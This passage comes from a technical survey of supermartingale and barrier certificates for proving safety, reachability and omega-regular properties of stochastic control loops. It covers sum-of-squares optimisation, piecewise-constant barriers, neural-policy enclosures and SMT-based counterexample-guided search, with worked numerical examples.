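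*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same split but uses a different automaton and a different safety bound. The automaton is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting states that the run must visit infinitely often. But it sometimes allows several moves, and the policy must choose among them along with its ordinary actions. For "eventually always a", for instance, the policy must pick the moment after which a is supposed to hold forever. Both functions have to satisfy their conditions under the same choices. A bad choice weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. In this example, a policy that never picks a moment gets a bound of zero, even if the system satisfies the formula.

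Their safety function W may be negative. It is at most some η ≤ 0 at the start and at least 0 at states the loop must avoid. While W is at most 0, it must fall by at least ε per step in expectation, and its one-step change must lie in an interval of length M. The loop then keeps W below 0 for ever with probability at least

1 − exp(8ηε/M²)

This follows from Ville's inequality. Hoeffding's lemma gives an upper bound on the expected exponential of a bounded random variable, which implies that exp(8εW/M²) does not increase in expectation under these conditions. This exponential is nonnegative, starts at no more than exp(8εη/M²), and is at least 1 once W reaches 0.

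Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and at each step adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1. If it passes 100, it freezes there. The specification is to visit x ≤ 0 infinitely often. While the walk is between 0 and 100, the function x + 2 stays nonnegative after the next step and falls by 0.5 on average, which establishes the probability-1 part of the proof. The safety part uses W(x) = x − 100, with η = −97, ε = 0.5 and M = 3. With these values, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the probability of failure.

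Choosing the exponential directly gives a tighter limit. The function exp(1.5(x − 100)) also falls in expectation at every step, and it gives a limit below 10⁻⁶³. The difference hardly matters for this walk, but it could for a system whose unsafe states are much closer. With the formula, though, the function to be found can be linear or polynomial, which makes the search much easier.

### Which certificates must exist

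A proof rule is complete for a class of systems if every system in the class that satisfies its specification has a certificate of the required kind. Knowing whether a rule is complete helps to interpret a search that finds no certificate.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy prove that the stochastic invariant is complete up to an arbitrarily small gap. For any gap ε > 0, there is a region I such that staying in I forever implies the specification with probability 1, and the probability that the loop stays in I forever is within ε of the probability that it satisfies the specification. For systems with finitely many states, the gap is zero.

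The set I contains all states from which the specification holds with probability above a small cutoff. This probability tends to 0 along a run that violates the specification, so the run eventually leaves I, and it tends to 1 along a run that satisfies the specification. The only satisfying runs lost are those whose probability drops below the cutoff and then recovers, and lowering the cutoff makes them as rare as we like. In the gambler's case, the cutoff corresponds to the ceiling y.

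The probability-1 part is harder. The first Streett supermartingales, from 2024, let W rise at states in B, but by no more than a fixed constant M in expectation. In *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, Kura and Unno (2025) use a short deterministic program to show that this limit excludes some programs that satisfy the specification. The program counts down from n to zero, adds one to n, and repeats forever. Let A be the steps of the countdown and B the moments between countdowns. Every countdown ends, so the specification holds. But a countdown from n lowers W by at least nε, and W rises by at most M between countdowns. As n grows, W must eventually become negative, so no such W exists.

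Kura and Unno therefore drop the limit on B, which gives the conditions stated above. W can then be m + 1 when the countdown is at m, and 0 between countdowns. They also show that such a certificate exists if and only if, from every state, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite. If a certificate exists, the bound W(x)/ε from the proof above shows that this number is finite. Conversely, if the number is finite from every state, using it as W(x) satisfies the conditions with ε = 1. Ranking supermartingales are the special case in which A is everything outside the target, so one exists exactly when the expected time to the target is finite from every state.

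Some loops satisfy their specification with probability 1 but fail this test. A gambler who bets on a fair coin with unlimited credit returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1, but the expected time to return is infinite, so no Streett supermartingale can prove that the gambler keeps returning.

In another example from Kura and Unno, whether a certificate exists depends on which state must be visited infinitely often. A process at 0 jumps to 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and then counts down by one per step. The average jump is infinite. If the specification is to visit 0 infinitely often, W(x) = x is a certificate, because 0 is in B and there is no condition on the jump. The process also visits 1 infinitely often with probability 1, but no certificate exists for that specification, because 0 is then outside B and the expected number of steps from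 0 to 1 is infinite.

Kura and Unno offer two ways around this. In a lexicographic certificate, W is a list of numbers, and later entries may rise when an earlier one falls. This covers some of the missing cases but not all, and their prototype tool finds such certificates for examples where the original Streett supermartingale fails. In the second kind of certificate, W(x) is a probability distribution over the number of future visits to A. The true distribution always satisfies the resulting conditions, so this rule is complete for specifications that hold with probability 1. Kura and Unno know of no algorithm that searches for certificates of this second kind.

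Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, achieve completeness with ordinary real-valued functions, at least when the states can be listed one by one. For each pair (A, B) they add an absorbing region J, a part of I outside A, with two requirements:

- From every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most some γ < 1.
- From every state in I, the loop later visits B, visits J or leaves I, with probability 1.

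The specification then holds with at least the probability of staying in I. A run that stays in I must visit B or J infinitely often. If it visits B infinitely often, it satisfies the pair. If it visits J infinitely often, each visit gives it a probability of at least 1 − γ of leaving A permanently, so with probability 1 it eventually does.

A casino that lends money illustrates the rule. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin while solvent. Once in debt, the gambler may borrow without limit but wins each bet only with probability (1 − δ)/2, for some δ > 0. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will end up in debt for ever. Here A is solvency, B is empty and J is debt. From one dollar of debt, the gambler becomes solvent again with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), about 82% for δ = 0.1, and deeper debts make this less likely. From solvency, the fair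 coin leads to debt with probability 1, so the gambler ends up in debt for ever. A Streett supermartingale can't prove this, because the expected time spent solvent is infinite.

The first requirement on J is a safety property, and a function like those in the previous section certifies it. The second is a reachability property, which needs a weaker certificate than a ranking supermartingale because the expected time may be infinite. Abate and Ichtchenko use existing rules for this, one of which requires that W does not rise in expectation and has some chance of falling by a definite amount at each step. Both the chance and the amount may shrink as W grows. For the casino, W can be the gambler's wealth plus one, which stays level on average but falls by 1 with probability 1/2.

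This works because a nonnegative supermartingale stays below some finite level r along almost every run. Whenever W is below r, it has a fixed positive chance of reaching zero through consecutive decreases. With unlimited attempts, W reaches zero with probability 1.

The resulting certificates are complete for specifications that hold with probability 1, and complete up to an arbitrarily small gap for those that hold with probability p. However, this result covers only systems with countably many states, and the closed loops in this field usually have continuous states. The decomposition into regions and the safety certificates are also valid for continuous states, but a complete reachability rule is missing. Any such rule would extend the result to continuous states, because the decomposition works with any reachability rule.

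### Existence and search

Completeness proofs construct their certificates from the quantities we wanted to know. They use the expected number of remaining steps as the ranking supermartingale and the probability of leaving I as W₀. If we could compute these functions, we would hardly need a certificate. The proof by Abate and Ichtchenko likewise defines J as the set of states outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most one half, but gives no method for finding those states.

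No algorithm can always find a certificate or correctly report that none exists. A program without randomness is a special case of these systems, and it has a ranking supermartingale on its reachable states exactly when it halts. Such an algorithm could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

In practice, one searches within a template, such as polynomials of degree four, which may not contain the certificate that must exist. The gambler's W₀, for example, is an exponential function, and a polynomial can at best approximate it over a limited range. More powerful rules also involve finding more functions and regions. With k Streett pairs, Abate and Ichtchenko's rule requires the region I, k absorbing regions and 2k + 1 supermartingales, all compatible with one another. Abate calls constructing certificates the practical crux of the whole approach.

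When a search fails under an incomplete rule, a weaker condition may help. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports experiments in which relaxing the requirement that W be nonnegative substantially raised the success rate of template-based certificate searches on specifications that hold with probability 1.

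## Certificates written by hand and found by convex optimisation

For a simple closed loop, one can guess a certificate and check its conditions with algebra. A computer search uses the same algebra but treats the certificate's coefficients as unknowns.

### Three barriers for one system

Consider the loop

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.1ωₜ

where the policy halves the error at each step and ωₜ is standard normal noise. The loop starts within 0.1 of zero, a distance of 1 or more is unsafe, and the horizon is N = 10. All three barriers below are at least 1 at unsafe states, so the failure probability is at most η + 10β, where η bounds B at the start and β bounds its expected rise per step.

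The simplest choice is B(x) = x². Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, so the expected change is 0.01 − 0.75x². This is largest at x = 0, which gives β = 0.01. Since η = 0.1² = 0.01, the failure probability is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11.

For B(x) = x⁴, the expected next value is 0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003. After subtracting x⁴ and completing the square, the expected change is

0.00036 − 0.9375(x² − 0.008)²

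so β = 0.00036. With η = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0037.

For B(x) = exp(25(x² − 1)), a standard formula for normal noise gives the expected next value as √2 · e⁻²⁵ · exp(12.5x²). The expected change is again largest at x = 0, where it equals (√2 − 1)e⁻²⁵, so β is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹². On the initial states B is at most exp(−24.75), so η is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. Together, these values give a bound of about 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

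All three cases use the same loop and the same inequality, yet the bounds differ by a factor of more than a billion. The true failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁶. A good barrier is almost flat near zero, where the state usually is, and rises steeply only near the unsafe states. Any rise near zero increases β, and β is added to the bound at every step.

Replacing 25 with 35 in the exponential improves the bound to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the noise limits how steep the barrier can be. At 50 or more, the expected next value is infinite, because the barrier then grows at least as fast as the tails of the normal distribution shrink.

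### Sum-of-squares optimisation

The calculation for x⁴ worked because B(x) + β minus the expected next value of B equals 0.9375(x² − 0.008)², and a square can't be negative. Sum-of-squares (SOS) optimisation searches for proofs of this kind by fixing a polynomial template for B and treating its coefficients as unknowns. If the closed loop is polynomial and the noise has finite moments, the expected next value of B is also a polynomial, and its coefficients depend linearly on the unknowns.

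Most barrier conditions need to hold only on part of the state space. For example, B ≤ η applies only on X₀. In the worked system, X₀ is the set where h₀(x) = 0.01 − x² is nonnegative. To restrict the condition to this set, we look for a multiplier polynomial λ₀, itself a sum of squares, such that

η − B(x) − λ₀(x)h₀(x)

is a sum of squares. Inside X₀ both λ₀ and h₀ are nonnegative, so B cannot exceed η. Outside X₀, h₀ is negative and B may be larger. For B(x) = x⁴ and η = 0.0001, the multiplier x² + 0.01 makes the whole expression zero, which counts as a sum of squares.

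The full program minimises η + Nβ while requiring each of these to be a sum of squares:

- B
- B − 1 − λᵤhᵤ, where hᵤ ≥ 0 describes the unsafe set
- η − B − λ₀h₀
- B + β − E[B(next state)] − λₛhₛ, where hₛ ≥ 0 describes the safe set

The multipliers are also unknown sums of squares. If several inequalities define a set, each has its own multiplier. The degree of B must be at least two, because a nonconstant linear function is negative somewhere.

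A solver represents a sum of squares by a matrix. If z(x) lists the monomials up to half a polynomial's degree, the polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals z(x)ᵀQz(x) for some symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. For the square above, the monomials 1 and x² are enough, and Q has rows (0.00006, −0.0075) and (−0.0075, 0.9375). Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the unknowns. Minimising a linear objective over such matrices, subject to these equations, is a semidefinite program. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is global.

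A search can find barriers that a person wouldn't think to try. In the worked system, the quartic ((x² − 0.006)/0.994)² lowers the bound from 0.0037 to about 0.0034.

The method can still miss a valid barrier within its template because some nonnegative polynomials in two or more variables, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares. It can also miss one if the multipliers' degree is too low. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2025) gives the example of a degree-six polynomial that is nonnegative on the interval from 0 to 1, which can be proved with a multiplier of degree six but not with a quadratic one.

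Raising the degrees makes the program larger. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, Q has (n + d)!/(n!d!) rows. At degree 4, that is 6 rows for two state variables and 28 for six. At degree 12, it is 28 rows for two and 924 for six. Nonlinear dynamics also raise the degree, and a quartic barrier composed with cubic dynamics has degree 12.

Amorese and Lahijanian tested versions of the worked system with two and three state variables, a less symmetric safe set and a starting region away from the centre. With a barrier of degree 12 and multipliers of degree 4, the program grew from about 3,000 unknowns in two dimensions to about 32,000 in three. In two dimensions, raising the multipliers to degree 16 increased the guaranteed safety probability from 0.952 to 0.997, but also increased the number of unknowns to about 16,000.

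Their paper also tries to avoid semidefinite programs by using Bernstein polynomials. When a polynomial on a box is written in the Bernstein basis, its smallest coefficient is a lower bound on its values there. For x² − x + 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, the coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 1, while the true minimum is 0.75. Rewriting it as a polynomial of degree three raises the smallest coefficient to 0.667. The barrier conditions become linear inequalities in the coefficients, so a linear program is enough.

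In theory, Bernstein bounds converge faster than SOS bounds as the degree grows. But the number of inequalities grows so quickly with dimension that the Bernstein programs often ran out of memory, and SOS gave better guarantees in nearly all the experiments.

### Almost-sure reachability

One can search for a ranking supermartingale in the same way, by requiring its expected decrease to be a sum of squares after subtracting suitable multiplier terms. Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani (2025), in *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems*, search instead for a pair of functions:

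- The drift function W is nonnegative and grows without limit far from the origin. Outside some bounded region, it does not rise in expectation.
- The variant function R is positive everywhere outside the target. Wherever R is positive, it has some chance of falling by a definite amount in one step. The chance and the amount may both shrink as W grows.

The drift function stops the loop from escaping to infinity, so the loop keeps returning to a bounded region. Each return gives it another chance at a series of decreases that reaches the target, so, as in the casino example, it gets there with probability 1.

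For the worked system with target |x| < 0.3, we can take W(x) = x² and R(x) = x² − 0.04. When |x| > 0.2 and the noise term satisfies |0.1ω| ≤ 0.05, the next state has absolute value at most 0.75|x|, so R falls by at least 0.0175. Noise this small has a probability of about 38%.

A 2024 theorem shows that such a pair exists if the loop reaches a bounded open target with probability 1 from every state and expected next values vary continuously with the current state. This gives a complete rule for one class of problems with continuous states, but it doesn't cover the more general targets that the temporal-logic certificates in the previous section need.

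The condition on R involves a probability, which SOS can't express directly. Kordabad and colleagues replace it with a stronger condition, that R falls for every noise value in a small ball around zero, as in the example above. The noise has a positive probability of landing in this ball if it can take any value near zero.

One multiplier restricts the condition to the ball and another to states where R is positive. The second multiplies R, which is also unknown, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. The method therefore alternates between fixing R to solve for the multipliers and fixing the multipliers to solve for R, shrinking the ball after each round. Each solve is a semidefinite program, but the alternation can stall without finding a certificate.

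Kordabad and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed polynomial template makes the method incomplete. For example, the random walk xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1ωₜ reaches every interval around zero with probability 1, but no polynomial can serve as W. Any polynomial that grows in both directions curves upwards far from zero, so the noise raises its expected value there.

Their SOS condition is stricter still, because it requires W to fall by an amount that grows with the squared distance from the origin. The expected time to return to a bounded region is then finite, so the condition excludes loops with infinite expected return times, for which the pair of functions would have been most useful.

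### Numerical errors

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic and satisfy the equations only approximately. Kordabad and colleagues warn about numerical instability, and their second example shows how serious it can be. In that system the first coordinate moves from x₁ to

x₁ + 0.05(−1.1x₁ + 0.15x₁x₂ − 0.005x₁³ + ω₁x₁)

with ω₁ between −0.5 and 0.5. They present certificates that the loop reaches the unit disc with probability 1 from every starting state. But from x₁ = 200 and x₂ = 0, the cubic term overshoots. The next value of x₁ is about −1,811, the one after that is about 1.5 million, and the loop diverges whatever the noise does.

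The published W is a polynomial of degree six, and its expected change has a positive leading coefficient of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which the solver presumably could not distinguish from zero. The paper's simulations start at distance 10 from the origin and reach the target.

Amorese and Lahijanian check their solutions against the constraints afterwards, and observed numerical problems with SOS once the multipliers reached degree 28. Because a solver's report of success is not enough for a sound proof, one can round the coefficients to fractions and recheck every condition in exact arithmetic, or leave enough slack in each condition to cover the rounding error.

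### Piecewise-constant barriers

Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use a much simpler kind of function. They divide the safe set into K cells and give B a constant value bᵢ on each cell i, with B = 1 on the unsafe set. The expected next value from a state x is then

Σⱼ bⱼ · P(next state in cell j) + P(next state unsafe)

so the condition depends only on the probabilities of moving between cells.

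Three cells are enough to give a strong bound for the worked system. The middle cell contains all states within 0.7 of zero, and the other two are the strips between 0.7 and 1 on either side. The certificate B equals 0 in the middle cell and b in both strips.

From a strip, the loop becomes unsafe at the next step with probability at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and is again in a strip with probability at most 0.023, so B does not rise in expectation from a strip if b is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. From the middle cell, the loop enters a strip with probability at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ and becomes unsafe with probability at most 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so β is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since η = 0, the failure probability over ten steps is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

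This is over three million times smaller than the bound from x⁴. The function can jump from almost 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. Mazouz and colleagues show that, as the cells shrink, the best piecewise-constant barrier gives a guarantee at least as good as any continuous barrier under the same conditions. Obstacles inside the safe region are also easy to handle by setting B = 1 on every cell that overlaps them.

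The probability of moving from cell i to cell j depends on where in cell i the state lies, so the method computes a lower and an upper bound on it for each pair of cells. The barrier condition must hold for every probability distribution within these bounds. The condition multiplies the values bⱼ by the worst-case distribution, and both are unknown. Mazouz and colleagues offer three ways to solve this problem.

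The dual method turns the whole problem into one linear program. For fixed values of B, finding the worst distribution from a cell is a linear program. Its maximum equals the minimum of its dual, a second linear program in which the values of B enter linearly. Substituting the dual removes the products and gives the exact optimum, but the combined program has about 2K² unknowns, or 12.5 million for 2,500 cells.

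The counterexample-guided method keeps a finite list of distributions for each cell. A linear program finds the best values of B against the list. The method then computes the worst distribution for those values and adds it to the list if it violates the condition. Finding the worst distribution only requires sorting the destinations by their values of B. Each destination receives its minimum probability, and the remaining probability goes to the destinations with the highest values first, up to each one's maximum. The permitted distributions form a polytope with finitely many corners, so the process ends at the exact optimum. The growing list can take a lot of memory.

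Gradient descent treats η + Nβ as a function of the values bᵢ alone. This function is convex, and each step adjusts the values to reduce it, using the same sort to find the worst distributions. The method needs the least memory but may stop before the optimum. The guarantee is valid even then, because one can compute η and β for any values the search returns.

A piecewise-constant barrier needs nearly the same ingredients as a finite abstraction, and the number of cells grows just as fast with dimension. For an eight-dimensional quadrotor model, Mazouz and colleagues start with 65,536 cells, equivalent to only four per dimension.

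One could also use the same transition bounds to compute the worst-case failure probability directly, working backwards one step at a time. The result is never higher than η + Nβ, because the worst-case probability of failing within k steps is at most B + kβ, and each further step adds at most β. The barrier's bound can be looser, but it requires only a single function that doesn't change with time and is easy to check.

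### Enclosing a neural policy

SOS optimisation needs polynomial dynamics, and a neural policy makes the closed loop non-polynomial. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, is affine on each of a very large number of small regions. Other networks use non-polynomial functions such as tanh.

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, solve this by enclosing the network between simpler functions. They study networks that predict the next state of a whole closed loop, with the policy included, plus normally distributed noise. They divide the safe set into cells, and on each cell existing software for analysing neural networks finds two affine functions, one below the network's output and one above it:

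Ax + a ≤ f(x) ≤ Cx + c

The SOS program then replaces the network's output with a new variable y, which may take any value between the two affine functions. Writing y₁ and y₂ for the lower and upper limits, the product (y₂ − y)(y − y₁) is nonnegative exactly when y lies between them, so a multiplier can restrict the condition to those values. For each cell, the program requires

B(x) + β − E[B(y + noise)] ≥ 0

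for every x in the cell and every permitted y. With several state variables, each has its own y, so the polynomials have twice as many variables. For six state variables and degree 4, the matrix Q grows from 28 rows to 91, and there is one such condition per cell.

The enclosure makes the bound more conservative. Suppose we know only that the worked system's next state, before noise, lies within e of 0.5x. With B(x) = x², the worst case raises β from 0.01 to 0.01 + 4e²/3. The failure bound over ten steps rises from 0.11 to 0.24 for e = 0.1, and to 0.64 for e = 0.2. Random noise pushes the state outwards only some of the time, but we have to assume in the proof that the enclosure error does so at every step.

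Narrower cells and tighter bounds on each cell both reduce the error. A method that needs less computation replaces the two affine functions with their extreme values on the cell, so that y lies in a fixed interval. For 0.5x on a cell of width 0.2, this interval has width 0.1, although an affine bound would be exact. In a pendulum model with one hidden layer and 480 cells, affine bounds gave a guaranteed safety probability of 0.995 and intervals gave 0.854.

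Deeper networks have weaker guarantees because each layer loosens the enclosure. With affine bounds and 480 cells, the pendulum's guarantee was 0.919 for two hidden layers of 64 units, 0.788 for three and 0.124 for five. Using 1,920 cells raised the five-layer guarantee to 0.492.

These figures appear to cover only a single step, because the published guarantees match 1 − η − β. If so, over ten steps the same barriers would guarantee about 0.95 for one hidden layer and 0.21 for two, and would give no guarantee for the deeper networks.

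Piecewise-constant barriers can use the same enclosures, which serve only to bound the transition probabilities. A wider enclosure loosens those bounds, so the worst-case distribution they allow puts more probability on dangerous cells.

When the guarantee is too low, Mazouz and colleagues add a correction to the policy's action. They compute a separate β for each cell and correct the action only in cells where β exceeds (1 − p − η)/N. In the pendulum model with two hidden layers, every cell needed a correction when there were 120 cells, but fewer than a quarter did when there were 480.

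For each such cell, a linear program chooses a correction that moves the next state towards the minimum of B. The paper justifies this by assuming that every SOS polynomial is convex, which is false for (x² − 1)², so the correction may not be the best one. The method then recomputes β with the correction in place, and the guarantee depends on that second calculation.

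## Certificates found and checked by SMT solvers

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The formula can join inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", which allows conditions that don't fit into a convex program, such as "at least one of these three valve settings satisfies the inequality". As a formula, the search for a certificate is:

there exist coefficients such that, for every state x, the conditions hold.

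SMT solvers are good at finding numbers that make a formula true, but a single set of certificate coefficients has to work for infinitely many states. Researchers either replace "every state" with a finite list of states that grows during the search, or use algebra to remove the quantifier "for every state" from the formula.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses a growing list. Jagtap and colleagues apply it to stochastic barrier functions as follows:

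1. Choose a template for B, the constants η and β, and a few sample states.
2. Find coefficients that satisfy the conditions at the sample states.
3. With these coefficients fixed, search the whole state set for a state that violates a condition.
4. If there is none, B is a certificate. Otherwise, add the violating state to the samples and return to step 2.

Step 2 is easy because fixing x makes B(x) a weighted sum of known numbers, so the conditions are linear in the coefficients. Step 3 is harder because the conditions are nonlinear in x, but it only requires finding a single state.

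Take the loop from the previous section, xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.1ωₜ, which starts within 0.1 of zero and is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more. Let the template be B(x) = ax² + bx⁴, with η = 0.01 and β = 0.003, so that a certificate would limit the failure probability over ten steps to 0.04. The expected change in B is

a(0.01 − 0.75x²) + b(0.0003 + 0.015x² − 0.9375x⁴)

and the samples are x = 0.1 and x = 1.

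In the first round, the sample 0.1 requires 0 ≤ 0.01a + 0.0001b ≤ 0.01 and, for the expected change, 0.0025a + 0.00036b ≤ 0.003. The unsafe sample 1 requires a + b ≥ 1. Suppose the solver returns a = 1 and b = 0, which satisfy all of these. The candidate is then x², and the solver next searches for a safe state where the expected change, 0.01 − 0.75x², exceeds 0.003. It finds x = 0, where the expected change is 0.01.

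In the second round, the new sample adds the requirement 0.01a + 0.0003b ≤ 0.003, which rules out x². Suppose the solver returns a = 0 and b = 1. The expected change in x⁴ is at most 0.00036, and the other conditions hold, so the search for a violating state finds none and x⁴ is a certificate. Other coefficients also satisfy the inequalities at the samples, and a less lucky choice would require more rounds.

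CEGIS stops at the first function that meets the chosen constants. Here x⁴ actually limits the failure probability to 0.0037, so one would run the search again with smaller constants, which Jagtap and colleagues do by bisection. If we demand β = 0.0001, the three samples 0, 0.1 and 1 require

0.01a + 0.0003b ≤ 0.0001, a + 0.01b ≥ 0 and a + b ≥ 1

These constraints have no solution, because the last two force the left side of the first to be at least 0.0002. So three states are enough to prove that no function in this template works with that β. But the loop may also run forever, finding a new counterexample to every candidate.

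Jagtap and colleagues searched for a barrier certificate and a policy together by requiring that, at each state, at least one of finitely many actions satisfies the expected-decrease condition. For a heated room with three valve settings, they report a quartic barrier that took about four minutes to find and guarantees safety over 50 steps with a probability of about 97.7%. For a four-dimensional model of a car keeping its lane, the search took about 30 hours, and the reported guarantee is 86.9% over 400 steps.

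In both cases, they looked for counterexamples by numerical optimisation, which can stop at a local optimum and miss a violation. They recommend a rigorous final check with another tool. The car example shows why this matters, because the polynomial printed in the paper is not a valid certificate. At the initial state where all four variables are zero, it equals 0.059, but it should be at most η, which is 0.031. At a sideways position of 2, which is unsafe, it is about 0.31 instead of at least 1. The cause may only be a misprint. Simulation with 100,000 runs put the car's probability of staying in its lane between 92% and 96%, so the claimed guarantee may well be true.

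### Turning the expectation into a formula

Solvers work with arithmetic and cannot evaluate an average over random noise, so we have to replace the expectation with an ordinary expression first.

If the noise takes finitely many values, the expectation of W is a weighted sum over the possible next states. For noise that is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, it is half of W at one next state plus half of W at the other. This works for any W that the solver can handle, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of independent noise sources. Three sources with ten values each give 1,000 terms.

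If W and the dynamics are polynomials, as in sum-of-squares optimisation, the expected value of W after one step depends on the noise only through the averages of its powers. For standard normal noise, the averages of ω, ω², ω³ and ω⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3, which produce the terms 0.015x² and 0.0003 in the example above.

The difficult case is a piecewise function with continuous noise. Even for W(x) = max(x, 0), the average over normal noise involves the normal cumulative distribution function, which is not a polynomial.

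In continuous time, the generator replaces the expectation, and computing it requires only derivatives. Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2021), in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, run CEGIS on a two-dimensional system that can switch between two sets of dynamics at any time. The formula requires the barrier condition to hold for both. Their barriers are degree-five polynomials with 21 coefficients, and searches took about three hours on average. One of the five barriers they needed had η = β = 0.25 over ten time units, so it gave no useful bound.

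### Removing "for every" with Farkas' lemma

When all the inequalities are linear, we don't need a list of samples. Farkas' lemma says that a linear inequality follows from a set of others exactly when we can obtain it by adding up nonnegative multiples of them and possibly loosening the constant, or when the others contradict each other. In symbols, the statement

for every y, if Gy ≤ h then cᵀy ≤ d

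is true exactly when there is a vector z with no negative entries such that either Gᵀz = c and hᵀz ≤ d, or Gᵀz = 0 and hᵀz < 0. The vector z lists the multiples. A statement about infinitely many y becomes a search for finitely many numbers.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, illustrate this with the loop xₜ₊₁ = kxₜ + ωₜ, where ωₜ is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and the policy parameter k is unknown. Starting from 100, the loop must settle permanently between −1 and 1 without ever falling below −1. Let W(x) = ax + b until the loop enters this band. While x ≥ 1, the expected-decrease condition is

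akx + b ≤ ax + b − ε, or a(k − 1)x ≤ −ε

The premise x ≥ 1 is the same as −x ≤ −1. Farkas' lemma requires a number z ≥ 0 with −z = a(k − 1) and −z ≤ −ε. Such a z exists exactly when a(1 − k) ≥ ε and a(1 − k) ≥ 0, and these conditions do not contain x. The values a = 1, k = 0.5 and ε = 0.5 satisfy both.

The clause about contradictory premises also covers the case x ≥ 1 after the loop has settled. The supporting invariant then implies x ≤ 0.9, and adding this to −x ≤ −1 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.1, so the case can't occur and needs no further checking.

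The difficulty of the remaining problem depends on which quantities are unknown. If we know the policy and the invariant, the conditions are linear in the unknowns and we can use a linear program. An unknown policy adds products of unknowns, such as ak. An unknown invariant adds more of these products, because its coefficients are entries of G and h, which the lemma multiplies by z. Abate and colleagues give this last version to the SMT solver Z3.

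The practical algorithm for Streett supermartingales works on the product of the closed loop and the specification's automaton. For each automaton state, it sets up a linear template for W and a set of linear inequalities for the invariant. It then writes out the expectations, applies Farkas' lemma to every condition, and calls Z3 once to search for W, the invariant and the policy parameters together.

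On eleven benchmarks, the algorithm took between 0.09 and 29 seconds. One benchmark is a room at 280 kelvin with noise of ±0.1 per step, where the temperature must eventually stay within 3 degrees of 295. In about four seconds, the algorithm found both a policy, which adds −x/32 + 4787/512 degrees at temperature x, and a proof that it meets this requirement. A hand calculation confirms the result, since the temperature settles around 294.5 and the noise can't keep it more than about 2.4 degrees from there.

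If the template contains a certificate, this method finds one, provided that the solver finishes. CEGIS doesn't guarantee that. But the restrictions are severe:

- The dynamics, the policy and W must be linear or made of linear pieces. This rules out most physical models.
- The expectation needs a formula of the same kind, and nearly all the benchmarks have noise with finitely many values.
- The proof establishes only that the specification holds with probability 1, so the method can't give a bound such as 99%.

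For polynomials, the problem is still decidable by a method called quantifier elimination, but the cost limits it to small cases.

Linear templates also make the requirement W ≥ 0 harder to meet. For example, if a program subtracts larger and larger numbers from x while x ≥ 0, the function W(x) = x decreases in every iteration but becomes negative when the loop ends. The function max(x + 1, 0) avoids this but isn't linear.

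Dropping the non-negativity requirement entirely is unsound for random programs, as *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* shows with an example. A variable x starts at 0 and jumps to −4 with probability 1/4 in the first round, to −8 with probability 1/8 in the second, and so on. The loop ends at the first jump. The expected value of x falls by 1 in every round, yet the loop ends with probability at most 1/2. The paper proves that a relaxed requirement is sound for polynomial templates when the noise is bounded. On 170 benchmark programs, using the relaxed requirement raised the success rate by 20 to 23.5 percentage points.

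### What a solver's answer proves

To check a fixed candidate, we give the solver the negation of a condition, such as "x is an initial state and B(x) > η". The answer "unsat" means that no such state exists, which proves the condition. If the answer is "sat", the solver also returns a violating state, which CEGIS can use as its next sample. If the solver reaches its time limit, the condition remains undecided.

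The solver dReal handles functions such as sine and exponential by dividing the state space into boxes and bounding the functions on each box. It returns "δ-sat" instead of "sat", which means that the negated condition has a solution after we loosen its inequalities by δ, a small tolerance that the user sets. The original condition may therefore be true or false.

In the example above, the expected change in x⁴ is at most 0.00036, so the condition barely holds with β = 0.00036. If δ is 0.001, the loosened query has a solution at x² = 0.008, so dReal can return δ-sat even though the certificate is valid. One remedy is to leave some slack. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.00037, the loosened query has no solution, and dReal must return unsat.

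Slack doesn't help where a condition holds with equality by design. A Lyapunov function, which proves stability, must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. There is no slack near the equilibrium, so many tools exclude a small region around it from the proof.

### Why sines, exponentials and networks are hard

There is an algorithm that decides whether any formula built from polynomials over the real numbers is true. This is impossible in general for formulas that also include sine, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. Such formulas can therefore express equations over the integers, and no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution. It is not known whether an algorithm exists for formulas with exponentials.

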